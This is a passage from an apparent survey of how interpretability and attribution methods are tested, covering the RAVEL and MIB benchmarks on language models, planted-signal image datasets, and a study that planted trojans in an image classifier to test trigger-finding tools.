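Like the tests on board games, several benchmarks for pretrained language models rely on a partial ground truth. Researchers choose a task and a variable that a model should need to do it, such as the continent of a city. They then use interventions to test whether a method has found where the model stores that variable. Because these are ordinary models trained on natural text, researchers have to assume that they use the variable.

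### Changing the continent of Paris but not its country

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether methods can separate the attributes of one entity inside Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. (The causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on partly random SAEs comes from this benchmark.)

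A method first proposes a feature for an attribute, meaning some part of the activation at the last token of the entity's name. The tester then runs the model on a prompt about Paris but gives this feature the value it has in a sentence about Tokyo. The answers should change as follows:

| Question about Paris | No swap | Continent feature swapped | Country feature swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which continent? | Europe | Asia | Europe |
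| Which country? | France | France | Japan |

Three scores summarise the results:

cause = share of prompts about the chosen attribute that now give the other city's value

isolation = share of prompts about other attributes that keep their original answer

disentangle score = (cause + isolation) ÷ 2

If swapping the continent feature changes "Europe" to "Asia" on 80 of 100 prompts and leaves the other attributes unchanged on 60 of 100, the method scores 80 per cent for changing the continent, 60 per cent for preserving the other attributes, and 70 per cent on average.

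Huang and colleagues compared methods that learn from different kinds of labels. Principal component analysis and SAEs find features without labels and use labels only to select the relevant features. An adversarial probe learns from the attribute values. The remaining methods learn from the answers the model should give after a swap. One learns a mask that selects individual neurons. Another, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a set of directions such that swapping the activation along them gives the right answer. Ordinary masks and DAS are trained only to raise the cause score, while their multi-task versions are also trained to leave other attributes unchanged. The table gives scores in per cent for cities not in the training data, with isolation averaged over a city's five other attributes.

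| Method | Continent, cause | Continent, isolation | Country, cause | Country, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 45.2 | 32.7 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| SAE | 15.2 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial probe | 21.0 | 89.4 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| Neuron mask | 70.0 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| DAS | 86.4 | 67.3 | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 68.2 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| Multi-task DAS | 69.2 | 92.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

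Only multi-task DAS came close to separating both attributes from the rest. Ordinary DAS changed the country most reliably but usually changed other attributes too.

An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score near 100, so the average of the two is about 50. Across all five types of entity, multi-task DAS averaged 60.1 on unseen entities and SAEs averaged 48.6, so the SAEs did no better than leaving the model alone. Reconstruction error was partly responsible, because each swap replaced the activation with the SAE's imperfect copy.

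No supervised method could separate some pairs of attributes, including country and language, and latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that, in this model, changing one attribute in such a pair unavoidably changes the other. The methods' shared failure supports this interpretation, but they all looked for directions or neurons at a single word position. They could all have failed to isolate an attribute stored in a non-linear form or spread over several positions.

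### MIB's circuit track

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a broader benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and both tracks share four tasks:

- completing the sentence with two names
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits
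- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- answering multiple-choice science questions from grade-school exams, known as ARC

In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's edges, and the tester builds circuits of ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. Everything outside the circuit takes its activation from a fixed altered input. For the sentence with two names, that input replaces the repeated name with a third one. If m is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit is

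f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] ÷ [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

Two scores then summarize f across all circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

A method gets a high CPR by finding the parts that help with the task, and a low CMD by matching the model. For example, a method that leaves out components that work against the right answer might have circuits with f = 2 up to half of the edges and f = 1 after that, which gives a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. A method with f = 1 at every size has a CPR of only 1 but a perfect CMD of 0. The highest CPR for Gemma on the sentence with two names was 3.20, so those circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as Gemma itself does.

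Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are usually the ones people hope to understand. A method whose circuits recover nothing with 5 per cent of the edges or fewer, and everything with 10 per cent or more, would still have a CMD of about 0.075.

MIB also includes a fifth model, whose circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained it for the task with two names, closely following the InterpBench method. They report its area under the ROC curve for edges, where 1 is best. The table compares this score with CMD on three combinations of model and task.

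| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, two names (CMD) | Qwen, two names (CMD) | Qwen, multiple choice (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
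| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

One integrated-gradient version moves gradually between the original and altered inputs, while the other moves gradually between activations in each layer. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges. Information flow routes uses no interventions and keeps an edge if one component's output resembles the next component's input.

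Mueller and colleagues rank EAP with integrated gradients on inputs first overall, followed closely by EAP with integrated gradients on activations, plain EAP and uniform gradient sampling. Methods that select nodes instead of edges did poorly, probably because each selected node adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

The methods ranked differently on the known circuit, where the overall winner scored no better than information flow routes, one of the worst methods on the ordinary models. Exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect directly, was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it used fewer examples and tested edges one at a time, while the evaluation removes many together. But noise from a small sample would push the score towards 0.5, not below it, so this result remains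 poorly explained. One known circuit is too few to settle which ranking is right, but it does show that a good CMD does not guarantee that a method finds the edges a designer put in.

The choice of ablation also affects the scores. On GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the altered input and 0.29 when it used averages. On the known circuit, averages did slightly better, with 0.78 against 0.73. Activations from the altered input may have done better on GPT-2 partly because they matched the ablation used in the evaluation, an effect that Mueller and colleagues acknowledge is expected. Seth and colleagues also point out that MIB's datasets are fixed, so users can't test methods on their own tasks.

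### Finding a variable inside an activation

In MIB's second track, the tester writes down a simple causal model of the task. For multiple-choice questions, it first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. A method has to find both variables in the language model's activations. The following pair of inputs, both about the colour of salmon, can tell them apart:

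| Input | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink | D |
| Source | E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F |

Swapping the position should change the model's answer to "C", the third letter in the base question, and swapping the letter should change it to "F". If the method has found neither the position nor the letter, the answer stays "D". The score is interchange intervention accuracy, computed only on examples where the model answers the original questions correctly.

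DAS learns its own directions for each variable. The other methods learn a mask over neurons, principal components or the latents of public SAEs. A simple baseline swaps the whole activation. The next table gives the average accuracy across layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position, multiple choice (Gemma) | Letter, multiple choice (Gemma) | Continent, RAVEL (Gemma) | Carry in addition (Llama) |
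|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

The best-layer figures can overstate how well a method works. Swapping the whole activation moves the answer letter perfectly in one layer, but that is guaranteed at the end of the network, where the activation already determines the next word. The averages are more informative, and DAS has the highest in all four columns.

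SAE latents did clearly worse than neurons on the multiple-choice questions and about equally well on continents. This comparison is fairer than the one between SAEs and DAS, because the same supervised procedure selected both the neurons and the latents. MIB takes the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct from the base input, so any information about the variable in that part never changes. This puts SAEs at a disadvantage, but it reflects a real limitation, since their latents have missed that information. However, the test covers variables that a researcher has already named, and many people use SAEs to look for features that nobody has thought of.

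The track also uses the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. The four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name carry both the name and its position in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues could partly separate the two by assigning position to three heads and the name to the fourth. They separated them better by using DAS to find directions inside the heads.

### The 2025 shared task

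MIB accepts new entries, and the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track and two methods from one team in the variable track.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of several circuit methods. Their best combination reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 with two names, compared with 1.85 for EAP with integrated gradients on inputs. Nikankin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the training data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. They also changed how they selected the remaining edges. The combined changes gave very low CMD scores on most tasks, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple choice, where plain EAP had 0.09. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the network instead of single edges. Their method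 had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task.

Small differences in these results mean little. Arad and colleagues describe all scores as coming from the private test set, but their baseline scores match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. On GPT-2, exact edge patching had a CPR of 2.39 on the private set and 2.30 on the public set. Using the private score cuts the averaged method's lead from 0.13 to 0.04. The results also include no score for any new method on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether the gains reflect better identification of a model's actual mechanism.

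### When the model may not use the variable

The addition task shows how a benchmark's assumption about a model's inner workings can be wrong. A person adding 17 and 25 adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. Mueller and colleagues assumed that language models also have a carry variable. If so, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method produced such changes reliably. On Gemma, all results were at chance, and on Llama even DAS averaged only 54 per cent.

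Mueller and colleagues mention that the methods may have failed to find the carry, that the models might represent it in a non-linear form, or that the models may not represent it at all. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in *Arithmetic without Algorithms* (2025) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". If so, there may be no single carry variable.

The choice of inputs can also make a missing variable seem present. With the base 17 + 75 = 92 and the source 11 + 71 = 82, removing the carry should give 82. But 82 is also the source's answer, so a method that has instead found the tens digit of the answer passes the test. DAS seemed to locate the carry in Llama's middle layers on pairs like this, but it failed completely on random pairs. With the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, removing the carry should give 32, while swapping the tens digit would give 72, which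 reveals the mistake.

RAVEL may have a similar problem with verbs. For verbs outside the training data, multi-task DAS changed the past tense in only 1.2 per cent of cases. Principal components changed it in 95.3 per cent, but their isolation score was 4.6, which suggests that they swapped the whole verb. A model that computes the past tense from the verb only when required would have no separate past-tense feature at the position tested.

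Mueller and colleagues concede that their causal models may not exist in the language models in exactly the assumed form, so a comparison is most informative when at least one method succeeds. DAS moved the answer letter in Gemma 95 per cent of the time, so the SAE latents' 73 per cent is evidence that the latents missed something. When every method fails, as with the carry, the scores don't show whether the methods are bad or the hypothesis is wrong.

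### Controls for supervised methods

This argument depends on DAS having found something real, but DAS is trained on the same kind of swaps that define success. In RAVEL, the multi-task version is trained on both halves of the final score, which partly explains its lead over SAEs. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference for methods that learn without labels.

The basic control is to test methods on new data. RAVEL tests them separately on new wordings and on new entities, and the results can be very different. Linear probes on one layer of Llama2-7B predicted latitude perfectly for cities from their training data in new sentences, but were right for only 18 per cent of new cities, because they had mostly learned to tell the training cities apart. MIB's private test set for the task with two names likewise uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

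Testing a method on new data can't reveal whether it is flexible enough to find almost any variable. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) checks for this with control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. If a method does almost as well on these, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. The benchmark tests linguistic behaviours, such as the rule that "ever" usually needs a negative word earlier in the sentence, and DAS performed strongly on it.

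The same concern applies to the shared task's variable track, where the winning team improved on earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear transformations of the activations. The gains could mean that linear methods had missed part of a variable. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that flexible mappings can also succeed on untrained networks. Running the new methods on an untrained copy of each model would help show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

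## Datasets with a planted signal for testing attribution methods

To test an attribution method, researchers need to know which parts of the input the model relied on, and they don't know this for an ordinary photograph. They therefore build datasets in which only certain pixels, words or table columns predict the label. They train a model on this data and check whether the attribution method identifies those parts of the input.

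Many of these tests cover the same methods:

- The gradient method scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated gradients works as it does in circuit searches, but between a baseline, such as a black image, and the real image.
- Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network.
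- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer and enlarges its coarse map to the size of the image.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers, in proportion to what each neuron contributed.
- LIME and SHAP alter pieces of the input many times and estimate each piece's contribution from the outputs.

### Scoring a map against the planted region

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, defined two scores:

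mass accuracy = attribution inside the planted region ÷ total attribution

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region

An older score, the pointing game, only checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies inside.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the planted signal occupies pixels A and B. A method gives A a score of 0.5, B 0.1, C 0.3, D 0.1 and the rest zero. The mass accuracy is 0.6, the share of the total score that falls on A and B. The two highest-scoring pixels are A and C, and only A is in the signal, so the rank accuracy is 0.5. The highest-scoring pixel is A, so the result counts as a hit in the pointing game.

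These scores mean little without a baseline. A map that spreads its attribution evenly has a mass accuracy equal to the region's share of the image, here 0.2. Always pointing at the centre scores well in the pointing game on ordinary photographs, because the object is usually in the middle.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

In an early test, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images covering every combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

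They confirmed that the two networks relied on different parts of the image. When they replaced the scene with grey, the object network's accuracy rose slightly, from 91 to 93 per cent. When they removed the object instead, its accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes. The scene network showed the reverse pattern.

A good method should give the object more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Among the pixel-based methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks. A related test used networks that depended on a pasted dog to different degrees. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed across these networks and always showed the dog's edges.

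Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods still highlighted the dog in more than 80 per cent of images, and only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient avoided this. Yang and Kim count these highlights as false positives, which is questionable because some of the dog's pixels may raise the output while others lower it by the same amount. They kept only positive attributions, so even a correct map would then show the pixels that raise the output and omit those that lower it.

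"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance", the paper that introduced BAM, argues that BAM is easier than real images, so a method that fails on it will probably fail on harder tests too. Supporters of compiled transformers make the same argument.

### Checking that the model uses the signal

If a model ignores the planted signal, a correct saliency map will not highlight it and will look like a failure. Testers therefore need evidence other than the maps to show what the model uses.

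In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animals in them. They concluded that it had learned to classify images by background, and that a correct attribution map should highlight only the background.

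They measured the visual similarity between each method's map and this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, scored only 0.08. When they weighted the ideal by the attributions for the background alone, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The second comparison is much less demanding, because it largely tests whether a method's map of the background stays the same when an animal is present.

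Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in the ground truth. A model they trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animals alone. Accuracy on backgrounds shows that the background is enough for a correct prediction, but the model may also use the animal, so an attribution map that highlights both could be right.

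They solve this by weakening the link between the original image and its label. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a signal that depends on the new label. With two classes, a model that ignores the signal has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image predicts them. A model that ignores the signal would then have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting 95 per cent of 200 test images right.

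The expected region also has to include places where the signal could have appeared. If images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of a second class have one at the bottom, a model may recognise the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as correct for every image.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, each on images altered with one of five signals: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They assigned the labels at random, so a network could predict them accurately only by using the signal. For the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, they expected nearly all the attribution to fall inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the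 image. Methods often identified the presence of a watermark better than its absence. None of them reliably detected the less visible signals, which people most need help finding.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as a measure of each word's importance. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The model's accuracy was over 97 per cent, but articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention. This is good evidence against reading attention as importance, but the model may still have attended to the articles indirectly, because its attention applies to representations that already include information from neighbouring words.

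Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a different check. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class carried a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They then added the signal to images from other classes:

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the signal's class

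They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three. They used the normal models to measure false alarms. The table gives the similarity between each method's map of a tagged dog photograph and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
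| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and the gradient method highlighted it slightly more. Without the normal models for comparison, the scores for models that used the tag would have looked like evidence that the methods worked. The differences were larger for X-rays of hands, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for models that used the tag and 0.46 for models that ignored it.

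In one study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for spurious models was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. Only warned participants who used TCAV, a method that tests for concepts chosen by the user, rejected these models, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals.

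In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues also tested wrong labels by flipping 10 per cent of the labels in the training data. They compared attribution maps for the same image from models trained with its correct and incorrect label. The maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so they may be of little use for finding wrong labels. They could still be accurate, because a model may rely on the same pixels whether it classifies a bird as a bird or as a dog.

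Researchers also use planted signals to check other tests of attribution methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes a test that needs no ground truth. The test ranked one variant of integrated gradients above the original, and the paper reports that this ranking agreed with results on a model with a known spurious correlation.

### Questions about rendered shapes

Arras and colleagues designed the CLEVR-XAI benchmark to include images with several objects, only some of which matter. It has 10,000 computer-generated images, each with three to ten simple shapes on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good attribution map should highlight that sphere. The network answered 98.2 per cent of these simple questions correctly, and the table gives the maps' average scores for those correct answers.

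| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Questions about several objects have no single correct mask. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the mask could cover only the cube or also the objects being counted. Arras and colleagues tried three definitions of the mask, and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

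CLEVR-XAI's ranking contradicts BAM's, in which Grad-CAM did well and Guided Backpropagation did badly. The two differ partly because BAM measures how a map changes between networks, while CLEVR-XAI measures which part of the image a map highlights. Grad-CAM's coarse map may also suit BAM's large pasted objects better than CLEVR-XAI's small shapes. When Arras and colleagues kept only large target objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

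On CLEVR-XAI, about four-fifths of the attribution that Guided Backpropagation gave to objects went to the right one. An edge detector that did not use the question could score well on this dataset by highlighting the edges of objects, but it could not concentrate on the right object to this degree. Guided Backpropagation's poor result on BAM therefore does not mean that its maps never depend on what the network is doing.

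The scores are also optimistic, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark itself, including how to combine the three colour channels, which requires a ground truth. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 when the baseline was the average image colour, a grey, but only 0.27 when it was black. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a grey baseline the grey surface gets almost no attribution whatever the network does. This probably explains much of the improvement.

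To support their assumption that the network looks at the target object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, since only the object shows its colour. The scores hardly changed. The network must use the object to answer such questions so accurately, but the similar scores do not show that it ignores everything else, because the methods under test produced them. Changing the other objects and checking whether the answer stays the same would be better evidence.

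### A variable that helps only in combination

Even when testers know where the label comes from, they may disagree about what a correct map should show. Suppose a model has two inputs:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels.

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
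|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Each value of x₂ occurs once with each class, so x₂ alone predicts the class no better than guessing. The best possible accuracy is 67 per cent with x₁ alone and 100 per cent with both inputs. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. In an image, x₁ could be the brightness of an object and x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, which shows only how strong the lighting is.

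In the third row, a method that multiplies each input by its weight gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. These scores are exactly right if the correct map shows what the model uses, because setting x₁ to its average, 0, lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 2. But if the correct map shows which inputs carry information about the class, x₂ should score zero, and 40 per cent of the attribution (ignoring signs) is a false positive.

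Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, take the second view. They built one linear and three non-linear image classification tasks with known class-related features. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors, and assigned importance to features with no statistical relationship to the class. The case for this standard is that people often read a highlighted region as evidence about the world. For example, a doctor may conclude that a disease is visible in the highlighted part of a brain scan. Zhou and colleagues hope that explanations will one day help scientists discover important features, and an explanation that highlights a suppressor would mislead them.

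Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the first view, which suits people who need to predict or repair a model. If the sensor for x₂ breaks and always reads 0, the model's accuracy falls from 100 to 67 per cent, and nobody could find the cause from a map that left out x₂.

What the model uses is the better standard for testing attribution methods, because many methods use only the model and one input, which isn't enough to tell whether a feature is informative. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent in a second dataset, and the class is the sign of x₁ − x₂. The same model is now correct for a different reason, and x₂ alone is now informative, because a high value makes the negative class more likely. The gradient method gives the same map for the input (3, 2) in both datasets, so it can't meet the information standard in both. But someone who wants to learn about the disease rather than the model still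 needs the information standard, which a map faithful to the model doesn't meet.

Suppressors also weaken some planted-signal tests meant to measure what the model uses. Zhou and colleagues assume that relying on a feature unrelated to the label always harms performance. That holds for their example, a white border added to random images, but not for the suppressor x₂. Their label flipping ensures that an accurate model uses the altered region, but the model may use other regions too. To tell whether part of a photograph has been brightened, a network might compare it with the unaltered surroundings. Attribution outside the region could then be correct, so the 69 per cent for SHAP may understate how well it did.

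The results of Clark and colleagues are similarly ambiguous, because a method may score below an edge detector either because it misdescribes the model or because it correctly highlights a suppressor. One remedy is to keep the surrounding pixels from helping the model, for example by giving every pixel independent noise. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, giving up realism for this kind of control. It acknowledges that these settings may look primitive, but defends them as a laboratory for examining methods before they are deployed.

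### Measuring the ground truth on the trained model

Testers can determine what a model uses by altering the input and measuring the effect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this for images, time series and tables in their 2026 framework. They start from FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. They measure each part's importance by removing it. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those the model was trained on.

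For the image test, they reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. For the time series, they followed each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of every point from the centre. The table has three columns with values between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They compared nine attribution methods with the measured importance. The results below give the overlap between each method's map and the map of measured importance, where 1 is perfect. RISE hides random parts of the input, and LORE derives its scores from simple rules fitted around one input.

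| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

No method did well on all the data types it was tested on, and the ranking of methods also depended on the score used. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap but the best score, 0.93, for separating important from unimportant pixels. A random map gets 0.5 on that score, and the gradient method got 0.50. LIME first divides the image into segments, which keeps attribution off the background but doesn't ensure that the right part of the bird receives it. KernelSHAP's failure on time series may come from its settings, since it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

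The gradient method's near-perfect result on the table says little about its quality. For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't remove a column but lower its value by 0.01, and the effect of such a small change is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP instead compared the columns with a value of 0. For the row (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), the two questions have opposite answers:

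| Column | Fall in the sum if the value drops by 0.01 | Fall in the sum if the value drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.0013 | 0.494 |
| x₂ | 0.0037 | 0.077 |

x₂ matters about three times as much as x₁ by the first measure, but x₁ matters more than six times as much as x₂ by the second. Both measures describe the same rule correctly, so a method that correctly computes the second gets a low score when it is graded against the first.

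Removing one part at a time can also miss redundancy, as with GPT-2's backup heads. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, both may get almost no importance in the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to removal-based scores in general. Removing parts in combination would reveal the redundancy, but testers would still have to decide how to divide the importance between the beak and the tail.

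## Models with planted trojans and hidden rules

An attribution method can highlight a planted signal only in an input that contains it. Someone checking an unfamiliar model rarely has such an input, because they don't know what to look for. Tests with planted trojans and hidden rules are harder because the developer doesn't tell the investigators what behaviour was planted. A tool does well if investigators who have it identify the behaviour more often than investigators who don't.

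### Detecting a trojan and naming its trigger

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In some tests, the only task is to determine whether a model has one. Examples are TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, and the detection track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

A detector can tell whether a network has a trojan without identifying the trigger. For example, it could learn from many clean and trojaned networks that the trojaned ones tend to have slightly larger weights in the last layer. That may be enough to reject a suspicious network, but it doesn't show which inputs to avoid. Tests of interpretability tools usually require finding the trigger or the rule itself.

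Even a correct answer to that question does not reveal the mechanism. Someone who discovers that a fork in a photograph makes a network output "cicada" can predict the error without knowing which neurons connect the fork to that output.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They chose triggers that people can recognise, four of each kind:

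| Kind | Trigger | Example | Success rate of the four trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the image | Smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn with a certain texture | Jaguar fur makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

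The researchers planted the trojans by giving a small share of the training images the wrong label and training the network for two more passes through the data. One image in 3,000 was enough for each patch or style. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of image. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should not change how it labels other objects. The researchers taught the network this limit by also adding the star to other images without changing their labels.

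They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

The main test was of feature synthesis methods, which don't need an image containing the trigger. These methods create an image, or a patch to paste into one, and keep adjusting it to raise the network's score for a chosen class. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, the result may contain fork-like shapes as well as parts of insects. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones based on the best of the seven. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, searches a collection of natural images for those that affect the network most like the synthetic patches do.

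Each method produced ten images per trojan. A hundred people saw the images from one method and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5 per cent. A further hundred saw the images from all nine methods together. The best method led people to the right answer 49 per cent of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, a share k of the answers came from real recognition, where

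k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k ≈ 0.42

None of the methods worked for style trojans. Combining all nine methods gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images made to activate each of ten neurons inside the network helped less than images made to activate the output neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually represent a trigger, so images for single neurons show many irrelevant features.

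The test was easier than a real investigation in some ways. The methods were given the class that the trojan produces, whereas an investigator would have 1,000 classes to check. People only had to pick the trigger from a list. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than errors that a network learns by accident. But an expert who could run further experiments would probably have done better than members of the public with ten images.

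### Four secret triggers

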